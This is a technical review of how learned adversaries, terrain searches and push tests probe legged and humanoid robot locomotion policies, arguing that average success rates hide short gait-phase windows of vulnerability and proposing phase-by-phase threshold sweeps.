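*LiRA* (2024) trains a real walking robot against an adversary that applies virtual horizontal forces. These forces act on a virtual impedance model, a rule that makes the robot respond as if it were held by springs, so unlike real pushes they reach the robot through its controller and not through its body. Mild forces have almost no effect, while those near the maximum can easily topple the robot, with a high risk of damage. The method uses the adversary to teach the robot when to stiffen and when to step, not to find the smallest push that causes a fall.

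Searching for difficult terrain can also expose weaknesses. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) describes each terrain with 64 numbers that set the position, shape and height of eight bumps or hollows. Its algorithm varies these numbers and keeps the hardest terrain it finds for each type of failure, such as stumbling, drifting off course or hitting the ground hard. One run can therefore find many weaknesses, whereas each of Shi and colleagues' adversaries converged on one.

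They tested controllers trained on ordinary artificial terrain, such as stairs and slopes, and counted a run as a success if the robot's main body never hit anything:

| Test terrain | ANYmal | Cassie |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Random, with extreme heights | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Found by the search | 59.8% | 74.3% |

Tests that looked thorough again overstated performance. The search can produce terrain that no robot could cross, which might explain part of the drop. For ANYmal, this probably explains only a small part, because a controller fine-tuned on terrain from the search succeeded in 91.4 percent of runs.

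In one of the failures, Cassie consistently veered to one side on a raised platform, but only when the platform had a particular width. A test with a few standard widths could easily have missed this, just as a push test at a few fixed moments can miss a short window when the robot is vulnerable.

In the terrain experiments, small changes in the robot's starting state sometimes led to very different results on the same terrain, which is a difficulty for any search of this kind. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues therefore ran each terrain 20 times and lowered its score if the results varied. A recorded sequence of pushes could be just as sensitive. If the robot starts in a slightly different posture, it will be in a different state at each push, and a sequence that once caused a fall may do nothing. An adversary that observes the robot can adjust its pushes, so its success is a more reliable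 measure than the success of a replay.

### Newer quadruped policies

No one appears to have published a learned force attack on a quadruped policy in 2025 or 2026. *Keep on Going*, the closest follow-up to Shi and colleagues' work, attacks humanoids. Recent quadruped papers usually test controllers with pushes set in advance.

*SafeMind* (2026) includes 50 N pushes in a set of "adversarial" stress tests. Its robot never fell in 200 trials and took 1.25 s on average to recover. Competing controllers failed in 3 to 8 percent of trials across the stress tests, which also included a sudden loss of friction, a gap in perception and a 10 cm drop. The pushes have a fixed size, however, so "adversarial" here means severe. The blind policy of Shi and colleagues also never fell, in five times as many trials, but the adversary then toppled it every time.

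*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tests a policy that combines several specialized networks. The real robot stayed up when a person applied steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 N and sudden pushes of 85 to 100 N, forces that almost always made earlier policies lose their balance. These forces are close to the limits that Shi and colleagues set for their adversaries, and the blind policy also withstood random forces of that size in simulation.

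The newest controller has the weakest record, probably because its test is harder. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) combines a conventional trot controller with a learned policy that adjusts the body's motion, the footholds and the stepping rate. Over a grid of disturbances, the robot survived 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for the conventional controller alone. Among versions trained without one of the adjustments, the one without foothold adjustment survived least often. Whether adjusting the stepping rate helped, and by how much, depended on the direction of the disturbance. Because the grid is fixed, it measures how much the learned adjustments help against typical pushes, and an adversary could still find combinations that the grid leaves out.

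## Whether adversaries choose their moment by the gait

The adversary that Shi and colleagues trained outputs a force at every control step without penalty, so its attack has no single moment in the gait cycle. An adversary with a limited number of attacks has to save them for the states where they do the most harm, and researchers can compare the timing of those attacks with the gait. Researchers first built such limited attacks against programs that play video games, and later against policies for a humanoid robot.

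### Choosing when to attack a game player

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked neural networks that play Atari games in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each network chooses its next move based on the last four screen images, and the attacker changes the images by less than 1 percent of the brightness range. An earlier attack changed the images at every time step, and most of those changes were wasted. In Pong, for example, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but loses the point when the ball is about to arrive.

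Lin and colleagues wrote the choice of moments as an optimization problem. An on/off variable b_t is 1 if the attacker changes the image at step t and 0 if not. The attacker makes the player's expected total reward as small as possible, subject to

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where L is the number of steps and Γ is the attack budget. Even 50 steps allow 2⁵⁰ patterns of on and off, about a million billion, so the researchers replaced the search with a rule of thumb. The attacker acts when the network strongly prefers one move to another, as measured by

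c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s)

The attacker measures the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely moves in state s. If the network gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" a probability of 0.02, the gap is 0.88. If all moves are about equally likely, the gap is close to zero. When the gap reaches a threshold β, the attacker alters the image so that the network picks the move that was least likely.

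Across five games, attacking about 25 percent of the steps cut the score as much as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues did not test attacks on a randomly chosen 25 percent, so this result does not show how much of the effect came from timing. Their Pong example shows the effect of timing more directly. A small change to the image at step 84 made the paddle move the wrong way and miss the ball, while a change at step 25 had no effect on the score.

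The rule does not carry over directly to walking, because a locomotion policy outputs a continuous target for each joint rather than choosing from a short list of moves. *ANNIE* (2025), an attack on robots that act on camera images, uses a schedule instead. One version disturbs the images at fixed intervals, such as every third frame. An adaptive version picks the frames during the movement and skips more of them toward the end.

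### An attack on a humanoid with a limited budget

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, gave an adversary for the Unitree G1 the same kind of on/off variable. They call it the critical attack policy, and the published version of the work, *Keep on Going*, renames it the selective attack policy. At each step the adversary outputs a set of disturbances, and the on/off variable multiplies all of them. Against the walking policy, the adversary can

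- add errors to the policy's readings of the robot's own motion;
- scale and shift the policy's map of terrain heights;
- add errors to the joint targets;
- scale the gains Kp and Kd of the PD controller;
- scale the joint torques.

None of these is a push, because none applies an outside force to the robot, though scaled torques do change how hard the feet press on the ground. The adversary receives everything the walking policy does, plus simulator data that the policy lacks, such as the body's linear velocity. It earns reward when the robot falls, and smaller amounts when the body tilts, rotates or moves up and down.

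A hard budget is awkward for reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a price. The adversary maximizes

expected sum of R_t − λ · (number of attacked steps)

where R_t is its reward at step t. Future rewards and penalties count in full, so every attack costs λ whenever it comes.

In any state, the adversary does best to attack if attacking now raises its expected future reward by more than λ, the penalty for each attack. Suppose that a fall is worth 1, the other rewards are negligible and λ is 0.1. An attack is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a fall by more than 10 percentage points. If an attack just before touchdown raises the chance by 15 points and an attack at any other time by 5, the best adversary attacks only before touchdown. At λ = 0.02 it would attack at every step, and at λ = 0.2 it would never attack. Lowering λ gradually should therefore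 reveal the most vulnerable moments first. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10 and found that the share of attacked steps fell sharply as λ rose, but they used the results to tune their retraining, not to rank moments.

This reward is better for studying timing than the survival penalty of Shi and colleagues, which favors quick falls. The critical attack policy receives the same reward for a fall whenever it happens, so the adversary can wait for a good moment without losing reward.

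Zhang and colleagues tested the policies under random disturbances and under the learned attack, with the same kinds of disturbance and the same limits. The published version gives these success rates:

| Disturbance in the test | Policy trained without disturbances | Policy trained with domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3 ± 7.3% | 94.4 ± 5.7% |
| Learned attack | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |

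Success means that the robot stays up while it crosses difficult terrain or copies a recorded whole-body motion. Each success rate is an average over the two tasks, so the table does not show how well the policies walked under random disturbances alone. A rate of 0 percent is the exception, because the average can be zero only if both tasks failed every time.

The attack is therefore very effective, but the table does not isolate the effect of timing, because the learned attack chooses both the disturbance and the moment. The researchers also trained a persistent adversary that attacks at every step, and they describe it as the stronger attacker. So choosing the moment lets the adversary attack less often, but it is probably not why the attack succeeds. The researchers could have measured the value of timing by keeping the adversary's disturbances and shuffling the moments at which it applied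 them.

### What the attack does at the stairs

The adversary attacks a larger share of steps when the task is harder. The share is low on flat ground and higher on slopes, stairs and broken terrain, and it is higher when the robot copies a dance than when it copies a simple walk. In one example, the robot walks over flat ground toward a staircase. The adversary does nothing until the robot is about to climb, then attacks on a few steps, and the robot falls.

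This is good evidence that the adversary distinguishes vulnerable states from safe ones. But the example involves a change of terrain, and Zhang and colleagues do not report where the robot was in its gait cycle. A stair affects the robot most when a foot swings over its edge or lands on it, so the attacks may have coincided with late swing or touchdown. They may equally have started at whatever phase the robot was in when the stairs came within range.

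The adversary may also strike at the stairs partly because one of its attacks, multiplying the terrain heights by a factor, only works there. The walking policy receives these heights as differences from the average height in a 1 m by 1 m square around the robot. On flat ground the differences are all about zero, so multiplying them changes nothing. Once a stair enters the square, half a meter ahead of the robot's center, the same factor can make the stair look too low or too high. If the adversary halves the heights, a 16 cm stair looks 8 cm high, and the foot may hit its edge.

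Scaling the torques has a similar bias within the gait cycle. If a knee exerts 60 N·m while it carries the robot's weight and 5 N·m while the leg swings, a 20 percent cut removes 12 N·m in stance and only 1 N·m in swing. An adversary that scales torques could therefore favor stance even if the robot were equally easy to push over at every phase. If the critical attack policy timed its attacks to the gait, that timing would not show when the robot is most vulnerable to pushes.

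Flat ground would be the most informative place to look for attacks timed to the gait, because the adversary still attacks on a small share of steps there, and stairs or slopes can't explain which ones. The researchers recorded the on/off variable at every step, and a simulator can also record which feet are touching the ground, so they could check for this timing by combining the two records.

### The claim about swing and touchdown

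The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* goes further than this evidence. It argues that a quadruped has a smaller stability margin while its legs swing, because fewer feet support it, and that a newly placed foot may slip. It cites Shi and colleagues as showing that attackers can exploit such phases, and suggests that an attacker could time disturbances by watching the robot's stride on video.

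The survey cites the result that the Miki policy failed only under combined disturbances. This result concerns how many kinds of disturbance the adversary needs, and it would be the same whether or not the adversary timed them to the gait.

The argument about swing is also too broad for a trot, because two legs are in the air for nearly the whole cycle. Touchdown is a more specific moment, and the pendulum model and the push experiments on simulated people both give reasons to expect pushes shortly before it to be destabilizing. The survey's suggestion is therefore plausible, but neither the model nor the experiments involve an adversary.

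Shi and colleagues do connect one failure to a gait event. The adversary they rewarded for overloading the motors drove a knee past its torque limit as the robot landed on a single foot. The failure occurred at the landing, but the adversary had been altering the robot's commands and tilt readings before then. Knee torque also tends to peak around a landing, so an adversary rewarded for high torque would produce failures at touchdown even if its actions didn't depend on the gait phase.

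### A push test that hit one phase by accident

The most direct recent evidence that timing matters for a learned humanoid policy comes from an error in a push test. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a policy for a 1.91 m, 69 kg simulated humanoid with random velocity kicks of up to 0.5 m/s. To test it, he reset a group of simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and kicked them all at once. Because the robots had started together and walked with the same rhythm, the kick reached them all at nearly the same phase of the gait.

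The results made no sense as a measure of strength. From one side, a kick of 0.5 m/s made 88 percent of the robots fall, and a kick of 2.0 m/s only 50 percent. The robots also seemed much weaker on one side than on the other. Bora then gave each robot its own kick time, drawn at random from a one-second window, which is longer than one gait cycle. Averaged over four directions, the share that fell now rose steadily with the size of the kick:

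| Kick | Walking at 0.6 m/s | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

The difference between the sides also disappeared. Bora calls it spurious, which is right for the policy's average performance. But the difference was probably real at the gait phase in which the first test pushed the robot, because one particular leg was free to catch it.

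The comparison gives a rough limit on how long the weakness lasts. With random timing, 3 percent of walking robots fell after a 0.5 m/s kick, averaged over four directions, so at most about 12 percent fell when kicked from any one direction. If a kick from the weak side topples 88 percent of robots during a vulnerable window and none outside it, the window can cover no more than about a seventh of the gait cycle. This assumes that both tests used the same policy at the same walking speed, which Bora does not report.

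A fall threshold that varies with phase cannot explain all of the first result. If a 0.5 m/s kick topples a robot, a 2.0 m/s kick in the same direction at the same moment should topple it too. Either the two kicks hit different phases, or the stronger one triggered a better recovery, such as an immediate long step. Bora does not report the phase of either kick, so the test does not show whether the weak moment was in swing, at touchdown or in double support.

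The standing robots fell more often than the walking ones at every kick size, so having one foot in the air is not a weakness in itself, at least for this policy. A walking robot is already moving a leg that it can use to catch itself.

These results come from one simulated robot and one training run, with no adversary. But they show that a kick within the training range can make a robot with a learned policy fall at one phase of the gait and not at most others. An adversary would have to find this kind of weakness.

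Other recent humanoid tests sort their results by the direction and size of the force. *ADP* (2026) kicks a simulated humanoid in four directions at 1.5 to 4.5 m/s, and *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) maps fall rates by direction and impulse. *HAFO* (2025) raises steady and one-second forces from eight directions until the robot loses its balance. Forces that last this long have no clear gait phase, but the kicks in *ADP* are instantaneous, so the researchers could sort those trials by phase.

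The evidence on timing and the evidence on learned adversaries therefore still come from different experiments:

| Experiment | What sets the moment | Push on the robot? | Falls sorted by gait phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Park and colleagues | the researchers | yes | yes |
| Bora | a timer | yes | one unstated phase against random timing |
| Shi and colleagues, blind policy | a learned adversary | yes, on the body | no |
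| Shi and colleagues, Miki policy | a learned adversary | yes, on the feet | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | a learned adversary with an on/off variable | no | no |

No known published experiment with a learned push adversary fills this gap. Three tests would fill it, and each needs only a simulator.

### A histogram of attack times

The simplest way to test whether an adversary times its attacks to the gait is to record when it attacks and plot the attacks by gait phase. An adversary that pushes all the time first needs an on/off variable and a penalty for each attack, like those of Zhang and colleagues, applied to forces on the body.

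Gait phase has to be measured from the feet, not from a nominal clock. In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a humanoid policy that could adjust its own gait clock learned to step faster than the default 2 s cycle, averaging 1.55 s when walking at 0.4 m/s and 1.71 s when stepping in place. If an analyst assumed a 2 s cycle when the real one was 1.55 s, a touchdown that always happens at 0 percent would appear at 78, then 55, then 33 percent in successive cycles, and an adversary that attacked at every touchdown would seem to attack at random.

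The contact labels that Wang and colleagues built for soft landings would mark the short stretches before and after touchdown. *Mind the Phase* (2026) labels quadruped states more coarsely, as swing-dominant with at most one foot on the ground and stance-dominant with three or four. It treats states with two feet down as neutral and excludes them from the analysis. This would discard almost all of a trot, so the analysis of a trotting robot needs to use the time since the last touchdown instead.

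Long stretches of the cycle collect more attacks than short ones even if the adversary ignores the gait. If the 10 percent of the cycle around touchdown contains 10 percent of the attacks, the adversary shows no preference for it. A standard way to measure preference is to treat each attack's phase φ as an angle and average the corresponding arrows on a circle:

R = | (e^(iφ₁) + e^(iφ₂) + … + e^(iφₙ)) / n |

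R is 1 if all n attacks come at the same phase and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. If attacks came at uniformly random phases, the probability of an R at least this large would be about e^(−nR²), which is about 0.002 for 25 attacks with R = 0.5. Attacks within a single fall are not independent, so n should be the number of falls, with one attack taken from each, such as the first.

The measure can miss a real pattern if peaks cancel. In a trot, attacks split equally between the two touchdowns would fall on opposite sides of the circle and give an R of zero. Measuring phase from the most recent touchdown of either diagonal pair avoids this. For a humanoid, leftward and rightward pushes need separate histograms because each is hardest to survive while a different leg is swinging.

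A clear peak in when pushes occur within the gait cycle would show that the adversary's attacks follow the gait, but not that this timing makes them effective, since pushes that only follow the body's sway would also produce a peak.

### The same push, earlier or later

Replaying a successful push at other moments tests whether its timing was necessary. Researchers save the simulator's state just before the push, restore it many times, and apply the same force a little earlier or later in the gait cycle. Lin and colleagues used the same save-and-restore method to test whether an attack could lure a game player into a chosen state. They saved a snapshot of the game, recorded where a series of random moves led, then restored the snapshot and tried to bring the player to the same place.

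In the pendulum example with one recovery step, a push of 5 N·s topples the robot only when applied in the last 0.11 s of a 0.4 s step. Moving a successful push an eighth of a gait cycle earlier can therefore make it fail. If the adversary's success depended mainly on the direction and size of its force, shifting the push would change little.

The experiment needs a control in which the push is shifted by one whole cycle. This puts the push back at its original phase, so the robot should fall again. If it doesn't, the replay is too sensitive to small differences in the robot's posture, and a lower fall rate at other shifts isn't evidence that phase matters. Repeating each shift many times, as Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues did with their terrains, would average out some of the effect of these differences. For a humanoid, a shift of half a cycle should also work as a control if the researchers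 reverse the sideways part of the push, because the legs have swapped roles.

Attacks made of many pushes need more care because each push disturbs the gait, so moving the whole sequence changes the phase of every later push by a different amount. One solution is to move only the last push before the fall. The result applies only to that push, and the earlier ones may have mattered more, for instance by slowing a leg so that it could no longer reach the right spot.

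### An adversary that cannot time its pushes

One could also train an adversary without phase information and measure how much worse it does. Shi and colleagues came closest to this with an adversary restricted to match human players, which still toppled the blind policy.

That adversary may have been less restricted than it seems. If the robot trots at two cycles a second, a pair of feet lands every 0.25 s, while the adversary chooses a new force every 0.2 s. Its successive choices then come 0, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 s after a touchdown, so each second it can start a push at five evenly spaced points in the step. Each push also lasts for most of the interval between touchdowns, so it could overlap a vulnerable window almost anywhere in the step.

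The adversary may also have inferred the gait phase from the body's sway, even without joint readings. Researchers could check whether this was possible by training a small network to estimate the phase from the adversary's inputs alone. If the network succeeds, the adversary could have learned the phase too.

A cleaner comparison would give two adversaries the same inputs and vary only whether they control the timing. Each would make one short push per gait cycle, choosing its direction and size from the robot's full state. One would also choose when to push, while a random timer would trigger the other. The difference between their success rates would measure how much choosing the moment helps.

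The comparison can reveal a difference only if the pushes are the right size. In the pendulum example, with pushes of 5 N·s, an adversary that chooses its moment could topple the robot every time, while one with a random timer would succeed with about a quarter of its pushes. With pushes of 12 N·s, both would always succeed, because the fall threshold never rises above 10.7 N·s. With pushes of 3 N·s, neither could cause a fall except in the last few hundredths of a second of a step. The limit on push size must therefore lie between the robot's lowest and highest fall thresholds, which researchers can find only by first sweeping the phase with single pushes. The adversary must also be able to switch its force on and off quickly, without the rate limit that Shi and colleagues used against the Miki policy.

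## Why average success rates hide short windows

Most push tests report the share of pushes that a robot survives. That share can be close to 100 percent even if a particular push at one point in the gait cycle makes the robot fall every time. Testing single pushes throughout the cycle would show when the robot is weakest.

### The average and the worst case

Let f(φ, θ, J) be the probability that the robot falls after a push of impulse J from direction θ at gait phase φ. A random push test draws these three values from some distribution p and counts the falls, which gives an estimate of the average fall rate:

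F = ∫∫∫ f(φ, θ, J) · p(φ, θ, J) dφ dθ dJ

Each kind of push counts in proportion to how often the test produces it. The worst case is the largest fall probability for any push in the allowed range:

M = max f(φ, θ, J)

The distribution p does not appear in M, because it makes no difference how rarely a random test would produce the worst push.

Suppose a robot has one vulnerable window. It always falls if the push comes within a certain 5 percent of the gait cycle, from within a certain 20 degrees of direction, and is among the strongest 10 percent of pushes in the test. It survives every other push. If the test draws phase, direction and size independently and evenly, the probability of hitting the window is

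0.05 × (20/360) × 0.10 ≈ 0.00028

or about one in 3,600. The average fall rate is 0.028 percent, and the worst case is 100 percent.

A test of 1,000 random pushes produces no falls with probability (1 − 0.00028)^1000 ≈ 0.76, so the engineer would report a perfect score about three times in four. Most of the remaining tests would produce a single fall, which the engineer could easily dismiss as bad luck.

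Sequences of pushes are much harder to find by chance. If the robot falls only after two such pushes in a row, a random pair has a probability of 0.00028², or about 8 in 100 million, of causing a fall. A million random pairs would have only a 7 percent chance of including a successful one. An adversary that has learned the sequence can produce it on demand.

Another robot might fall after 0.028 percent of pushes regardless of their phase, direction or size, for instance because its state estimate occasionally fails. Both robots have the same average fall rate, so a test that only counts falls can't distinguish them. But an attacker who knows the window topples the robot with that window on the first attempt, and gains nothing against the other robot by choosing the push carefully.

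### No falls in n trials

If a robot completes n independent trials without a fall, the 95 percent upper limit on its average fall rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If the true fall rate is p, the chance of seeing no falls in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

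*SafeMind* reports no falls in 200 trials with pushes of 50 N. By the rule of three, the fall rate in that test could be as high as 1.5 percent, more than 50 times the rate in the window example. The test was large enough to distinguish SafeMind from its competitors, because the best of them failed 3 percent of the time, and a controller with that failure rate would complete 200 trials without a failure only about once in 440 attempts.

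A test of 200 random pushes is too small to rule out a short window. Suppose a 50 N push makes the robot fall only if it lands in a window covering 5 percent of the gait cycle and 20 degrees of push direction. If the pushes come at random moments from random directions, each has a 0.05 × 20/360, or 0.28 percent, chance of hitting the window, and the robot would get through all 200 without falling 57 percent of the time.

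The rule also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the pushes of interest. In Bora's first test, all the robots received the kick at nearly the same phase, so adding more robots would have tightened the limit only for that phase.

Fall counts leave out useful information about near misses. During the 50 N pushes, SafeMind's robot violated at least one safety limit, such as body tilt or foot clearance, in 1.14 percent of time steps. A cluster of these violations at one gait phase could point to a weak moment before any trial ended in a fall.

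In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues measured how much random testing can miss. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, starting from varied poses. The median of five trained versions fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than they used to train the robot, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

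They then built a search that needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. Early versions of the policy had fallen often during training, so they used those falls to train a second network that predicts the chance of a fall from the starting pose. The search draws many poses, runs only the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeats until the robot falls. This works only if the early versions fail in roughly the same situations as the final one. Expected testing time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

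The experiment involved no pushes and no walking, so its numbers do not carry over to gait windows, but its method might. Half-trained locomotion policies fall often enough to show which gait phases and push directions are hard, so a tester could focus on those when testing the finished policy. This search would miss a window that appears only late in training.

Random testing also makes policies hard to compare. When Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 were tied with no falls even after 500,000 episodes of random testing. Testing guided by the fall predictor led to a policy more than three times as robust. Standard tests are also very inefficient at finding rare failures in other learned controllers, according to *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022).

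### Why training has the same blind spot

Reinforcement learning maximizes an expected return, which is also an average over the pushes the simulator draws. A short window has little effect on this average, as the training setup of Banuş and colleagues illustrates. Their quadruped receives at most 1.25 points per control step and loses 10 points for a fall, and each step counts 0.995 times as much as the one before. A perfect walk is therefore worth at most 1.25/(1 − 0.995) = 250 points. A fall lowers the return by up to 260 points, which consists of the 10-point penalty and up to 250 points that the robot can no longer receive.

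The simulator kicks the robot about once every 2 s, or 200 control steps. Discounting gives little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps ahead, so the return reflects roughly one kick. If that kick has a probability of 0.00028 of hitting the example window, closing the window would raise the return by at most 0.00028 × 260 ≈ 0.07 points, or 0.03 percent.

Closing the window could easily lose more reward than it gains. The reward penalizes large and abrupt actions, and a robot that keeps a leg ready for a rare push may need slightly larger or more abrupt actions on every step. If this lowers the reward from ordinary walking by more than 0.03 percent, the policy with the window scores higher, and a perfect training algorithm would keep it.

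The window is also hard to learn about. In the humanoid training of Wang and colleagues, each round covers about 49,000 control steps and 116 pushes, so a push would hit the example window about once in 30 rounds. The resulting fall would be a small part of that round's data from 2,048 robots. Over the full 50,000 rounds, the window would still receive about 1,600 pushes. The policy also learns from pushes just outside the window, because a neural network tends to respond to similar situations in similar ways. A window therefore remains after training mainly where the response that works for neighboring pushes fails inside it.

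Robots get even less practice with timed sequences of pushes. Wang and colleagues space their pushes so far apart that two never land in the same step. Shi and colleagues used random forces in training that follow one another closely, but these rarely occur in a harmful order.

Kicking a robot on a fixed timer can narrow the range of gait phases at which the kicks land. Banuş and colleagues give their robot a chance of a kick every 1.6 s, which is exactly four cycles of its gait clock at 0.4 s per cycle, unless the policy changes it. One version of their controller could not change its rhythm, so every kick within a training episode would have landed at the same phase. If every episode also started at the same phase, training would have covered only one phase. In a test that varied the phase, this version survived only 1.1 percentage points less often than the full controller, so any such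 gap in training did little harm on average.

Designers already adjust the other two quantities. Banuş and colleagues draw three quarters of their kicks from the upper half of the size range, which raises the share of kicks in the top 10 percent of the range from 10 to 15 percent. Their curriculum does not similarly favor any part of the gait cycle.

When the test uses the same distribution as training, as in the experiment of Park and colleagues, the two share their blind spots.

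### What current push tests can detect

*Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion* (Esteban, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) varied the timing of pushes on a simulated humanoid, Achilles. The robot has no learned policy. A pendulum model proposes footsteps, and a planner works out the motion of the whole body and can change when the feet land. In each trial, a random horizontal force acted on the robot's base for 0.1 s, with push times spread evenly over the gait cycle. The robot was still standing 4 s later in 62 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent when it followed the pendulum model alone.

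Esteban and colleagues plotted the pushes and found no clear boundary between those that the robot survived and those that made it fall. They say that the random timing blurs this boundary, since the same push can be easier or harder to survive depending on when it arrives. They also describe how this could happen in their controller. Depending on where the robot is in its gait cycle, the pendulum model may make it lift its right leg after a push to the left, when stepping out with the left leg would help more.

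The overlap between falls and recoveries shows how much the fall threshold varies, which the 62 percent average hides. In any one direction, the weakest push that caused a fall estimates the lowest threshold, and the strongest push the robot survived estimates the highest. With few pushes per direction, this range will look narrower than it is because few of them hit the robot's weakest moment. Coloring each point by gait phase would show whether phase explains the overlap.

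*ADP* reports J80, the largest impulse at which the success rate, averaged over four directions, stays above 80 percent. The paper's policy reached 115.5 N·s, and the best competitor, a policy rewarded for imitating the style of reference motions, reached 99 N·s. J80 is more useful than a success rate at one arbitrary force because it shows roughly how strong a push the robot can usually take.

The measure leaves room for large weaknesses. Because it averages over four directions, a robot could fall after nearly 80 percent of the kicks from one side and still pass, provided that it survived all the others. It can also rank two policies in the wrong order for anyone worried about timing. The following thresholds are illustrative and apply to every direction:

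| | Threshold in 90% of the cycle | Threshold in the other 10% | J80 | Weakest push that causes a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 N·s | 100 N·s | 100 N·s | 100 N·s |
| Policy B | 120 N·s | 40 N·s | 120 N·s | 40 N·s |

Policy B scores 20 percent better on J80, but a well-timed push of less than half the strength makes it fall.

The differences in *ADP* are also coarse. The kicks rise in steps of 0.5 m/s, or 16.5 N·s for this 33 kg robot, so the gap between 99 and 115.5 N·s is a single step. The competitor's figures are slightly inconsistent, since it survived only 73.4 percent of kicks at 99 N·s, which should put its J80 lower. Separate sets of trials could explain this. The published success rates are all multiples of 1/128, which would fit 32 robots for each of the four directions, and with so few trials chance can shift a rate by several points.

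The paper doesn't state when in the step the kicks land. If the 32 robots for each direction had random phases, one or two would be in a window that covers 5 percent of the cycle. If they all started together, as Bora's did, all or none of them would be in the window.

Of the three tests, the one by Banuş and colleagues is the best at detecting short windows. It gives each policy 100 kicks, at phases sampled over the gait, for every combination of six directions (four horizontal, plus up and down) and ten kick sizes. All three of their trained policies survived every kick of up to 2 m/s. If 100 kicks in one direction at one size cause no falls, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that any window there is no longer than about 3 percent of the cycle, or 12 milliseconds for a 0.4 s cycle.

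This is good evidence that the controller has no short window for single kicks of those sizes in those directions. However, the four horizontal directions are 90 degrees apart, so a randomly placed range of directions 20 degrees wide would contain none of them 78 percent of the time.

Above 2 m/s, the results are harder to interpret because the survival rate drops gradually as the kicks get stronger. At 4.19 m/s to the left, the controller survives half of the kicks. This could mean that it falls after every kick in one half of the gait cycle and none in the other, or that it falls half the time at every phase. Banuş and colleagues repeated the test with 0.2 s forces and found similar trends, but a force that long cannot reveal a short window.

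The paper describes its headline figure, 77 percent survival, as the expected survival rate when each tested combination is equally likely. The figure depends on which combinations were tested. If the strongest kick had been 2 m/s, the same controller would have scored 100 percent, and adding kicks stronger than those tested would have lowered the score. The paper therefore treats the figure as secondary to the survival curves for each direction.

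### A threshold for every phase

Measuring the fall threshold for each phase and direction would answer the questions that these averages leave open. A simulation could do this by kicking the robot at 20 evenly spaced phases, in 24 directions and with 10 kick sizes, repeating each combination 10 times with different sensor noise and friction. That takes 48,000 kicks, or about 24 batches on a simulator that runs 2,048 robots at once. Researchers who train policies with thousands of simulated robots could run this test on their existing setup.

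In the window example, the sweep is certain to hit the window because it tests phases 5 percent of the cycle apart and directions 15 degrees apart, and always includes the strongest kicks. The robot falls 10 times out of 10 for at least one combination. The same number of random pushes, 48,000, would hit the window about 13 times, so the sweep does not produce many more falls. But the sweep's falls come from repeating the same push, which makes the pattern obvious. The 13 falls from random pushes give a fall rate of 0.03 percent, and the pattern appears only when someone sorts them by phase and direction.

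Evaluations should report the resulting curve along with its minimum and the phase and direction where the minimum occurs. The gap between the minimum and the typical threshold shows how much an attacker could gain from timing, and the width of the dip shows how precisely the attacker would have to time the push. A flat curve would be evidence that timing matters little for that policy, at least for single kicks.

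Researchers should test the full range of kick sizes at each phase. Searching for the threshold with a few kicks of increasing strength would save time, but it assumes that a stronger kick is always worse, and in Bora's synchronized test a weaker kick toppled more robots than a stronger one. The lowest of 480 measured thresholds will also be partly due to chance, so researchers should retest the few combinations with the lowest thresholds in fresh trials before reporting a minimum.

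The sweep would still miss harmful sequences of pushes, which take a learned adversary or another kind of search to find.

### Accidental and deliberate pushes

An average may still be the right measure. People who bump into a warehouse robot do not time the contact to its gait, so a manager needs the average rate to estimate how often the robot will fall. If people bump it 20 times a day and the example fall rate of 0.028 percent applies, it will fall about twice a year. Judging this robot by its worst case would greatly overstate its risk of falling, and making it more stable during the short window could make it slower or less efficient for little benefit.

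This argument holds only if the test pushes match those the robot will meet. The sizes and directions of real bumps are seldom known, and their timing isn't always independent of the gait. A curb catches a foot only while it is swinging. A cart that the robot pulls may tug at it once per step, at about the same phase each time. If half of all pushes came in the window's 5 percent of the cycle, the same policy would fall ten times as often as it would if pushes were spread evenly over the cycle.

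Even where the average is the right measure, random testing may be too slow to estimate it. Uesato and colleagues describe a company that considers one crash worse than the loss of 100 million miles of driving. To show that its cars crash less than once in that distance, the company would have to drive them at least that far. The operator of a fleet of humanoids has the same problem on a smaller scale if a falling robot could injure someone.

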